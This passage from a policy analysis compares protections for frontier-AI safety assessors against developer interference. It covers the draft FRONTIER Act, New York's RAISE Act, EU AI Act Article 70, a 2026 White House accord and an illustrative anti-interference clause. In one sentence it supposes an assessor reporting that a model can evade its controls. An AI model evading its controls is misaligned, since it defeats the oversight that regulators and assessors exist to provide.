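The draft would also have a federal judge in Washington, rather than the Commerce Secretary, decide whether to stop a model. This protects the decision well against pressure, because federal judges have life tenure and a developer may not lobby one privately about a pending case. However, the judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked, so the developer would still have just one department to persuade, as under the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also require a court case before anyone could stop the model,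 whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect immediately.

After the June export controls, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a single formal route. Its framework from that month was broader in tone, proposing that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the draft represents that framework, but it is debatable whether an agency that has to petition a court has that authority.

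### State laws and the federal override

State laws on frontier AI mostly regulate what developers disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the core idea that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

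The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts oversight in a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's costs. This charge is closer to a proper levy than the FRONTIER Act's fees, which cover only the cost of a register of developers. The officials who license IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would therefore depend on annual appropriations. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the federal fines, these are fixed sums.

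California legislators have also considered rules for assessors. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. In May 2026, Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* still listed auditor accreditation among the steps states might take next.

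The FRONTIER Act would not itself protect assessors from pressure by developers, and it could prevent states from doing so. Its text bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers that concern disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A state law that forbade developers to threaten their assessors would arguably impose such an obligation. General laws against bribery or fraud would still apply, because the override exempts laws that don't target AI developers. The sponsor reportedly plans to override only weaker state laws, which would probably solve the problem.

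The June draft raised the same concern. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Anthropic has told lawmakers that the override in its own draft was "not precise enough" and that it will reword it. Anthropic's earlier summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had argued that any override should be "surgical".

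### The EU's split between national authorities and the AI Office

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires the authorities that each member state appoints to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must not do anything incompatible with their duties. But these authorities mainly supervise AI products and systems in use, rather than frontier AI.

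Article 70 also requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and to report to the European Commission every two years on whether the resources suffice. This makes it harder for a government to underfund an authority without anyone noticing. But the article lacks the GDPR's ban on taking instructions and its protection against dismissal. In some sensitive areas, such as police use of AI, member states must appoint data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence, so officials enforcing the same Act in the same country may have quite different protection.

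The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office has no separate legal existence to protect. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments or other bodies, and they forbid member states to try to influence commissioners. The ban on trying to influence commissioners does not bind companies, and neither does the similar rule for the European Central Bank.

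Those guarantees also apply to commissioners rather than to the official who runs a model evaluation. Her superiors are responsible for promoting European AI, and their colleagues negotiate trade with the United States. If a developer persuaded a commissioner that a fine would damage European AI or the trade talks, no clause in the AI Act would protect the official's decision. The Office's powers to demand documents and test models make it difficult to deceive, but they don't make it independent of the Commission.

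### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A board committee could be useful because the auditor could approach it over the heads of the managers the auditor is criticising.

But the accord creates no legal duty and nobody can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor over a harsh report would risk only bad publicity. Two weeks before the signing, groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen warned in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for compulsory, independent audits, but their minimum demands did not include a ban on pressuring auditors.

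### A draft clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no bill. It supplies the six elements that a ban on interference needs.

1. A frontier developer, or anyone acting at its direction, must not threaten, punish, reward or mislead a protected person if it knows or should know that this could improperly change, delay or suppress a safety finding.
2. Protected persons are the regulator's staff, licensed assessors and the assessors' staff.
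3. For one year after an unfavourable finding, a developer may not end, decline to renew or cut back an assessor's engagement, or reduce a protected person's access, without the regulator's written consent.
4. A developer may dispute a finding on the record, petition any public official and bring any lawsuit that a reasonable litigant could expect to win.
5. A breach carries a civil penalty of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and a deliberate breach is a crime. The regulator enforces the civil penalty, and a protected person may sue for losses.

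The FRONTIER Act would allow a developer to replace an IVO a month after the IVO reported that a model can evade its controls. Under paragraph 3, the developer would first need the regulator's consent, so nobody would have to prove why it wanted the change. Because this could leave a developer with an incompetent assessor for a while, the regulator should have to decide within a few weeks. It should also have to publish its reasons, which would discourage it from consenting as a favour to the developer.

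Paragraph 3 of the draft would apply to a developer that gave an assessor an older version of a model, or slowed the assessor's connection until testing became impractical. But if criminals stole the assessor's password, the developer would have to keep the account open until the regulator replied. The clause needs an exception for security emergencies that lets the developer suspend access immediately, provided it tells the regulator the same day and restores access as soon as the danger has passed.

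A job offer is harder to judge. If a developer offers an inspector a senior post while she is assessing its model, it should know that the offer could influence her, so paragraph 1 applies even if nobody mentions the assessment. The clause should not cover an inspector who answers a public advertisement a year later. It also cannot cover an inspector who only hopes for an offer, and a cooling-off period should address that case instead.

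The clause mostly fails when the developer calls a minister. Paragraph 4 protects the call, and the US Constitution probably would too, even if the developer asked the minister to replace the inspector. Lying to the minister might still breach paragraph 1 if the lie was a way of punishing the inspector, but an honest complaint would not. Paragraph 4 would also have protected Fannie Mae's request for an Inspector General inquiry. The remedy has to bind the minister, who could be required to publish any request to intervene in a particular case.

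Paragraph 4 protects a developer that challenges the regulator's order with a reasonable argument, however long the case lasts. But a developer breaches paragraph 1 if it sues an evaluator personally over an accurate finding with no realistic hope of winning, because it is punishing her. Even a hopeless suit is expensive to defend, so the clause also needs a sixth paragraph that gives her immunity for actions taken in good faith and requires the regulator to pay her legal costs as they arise.
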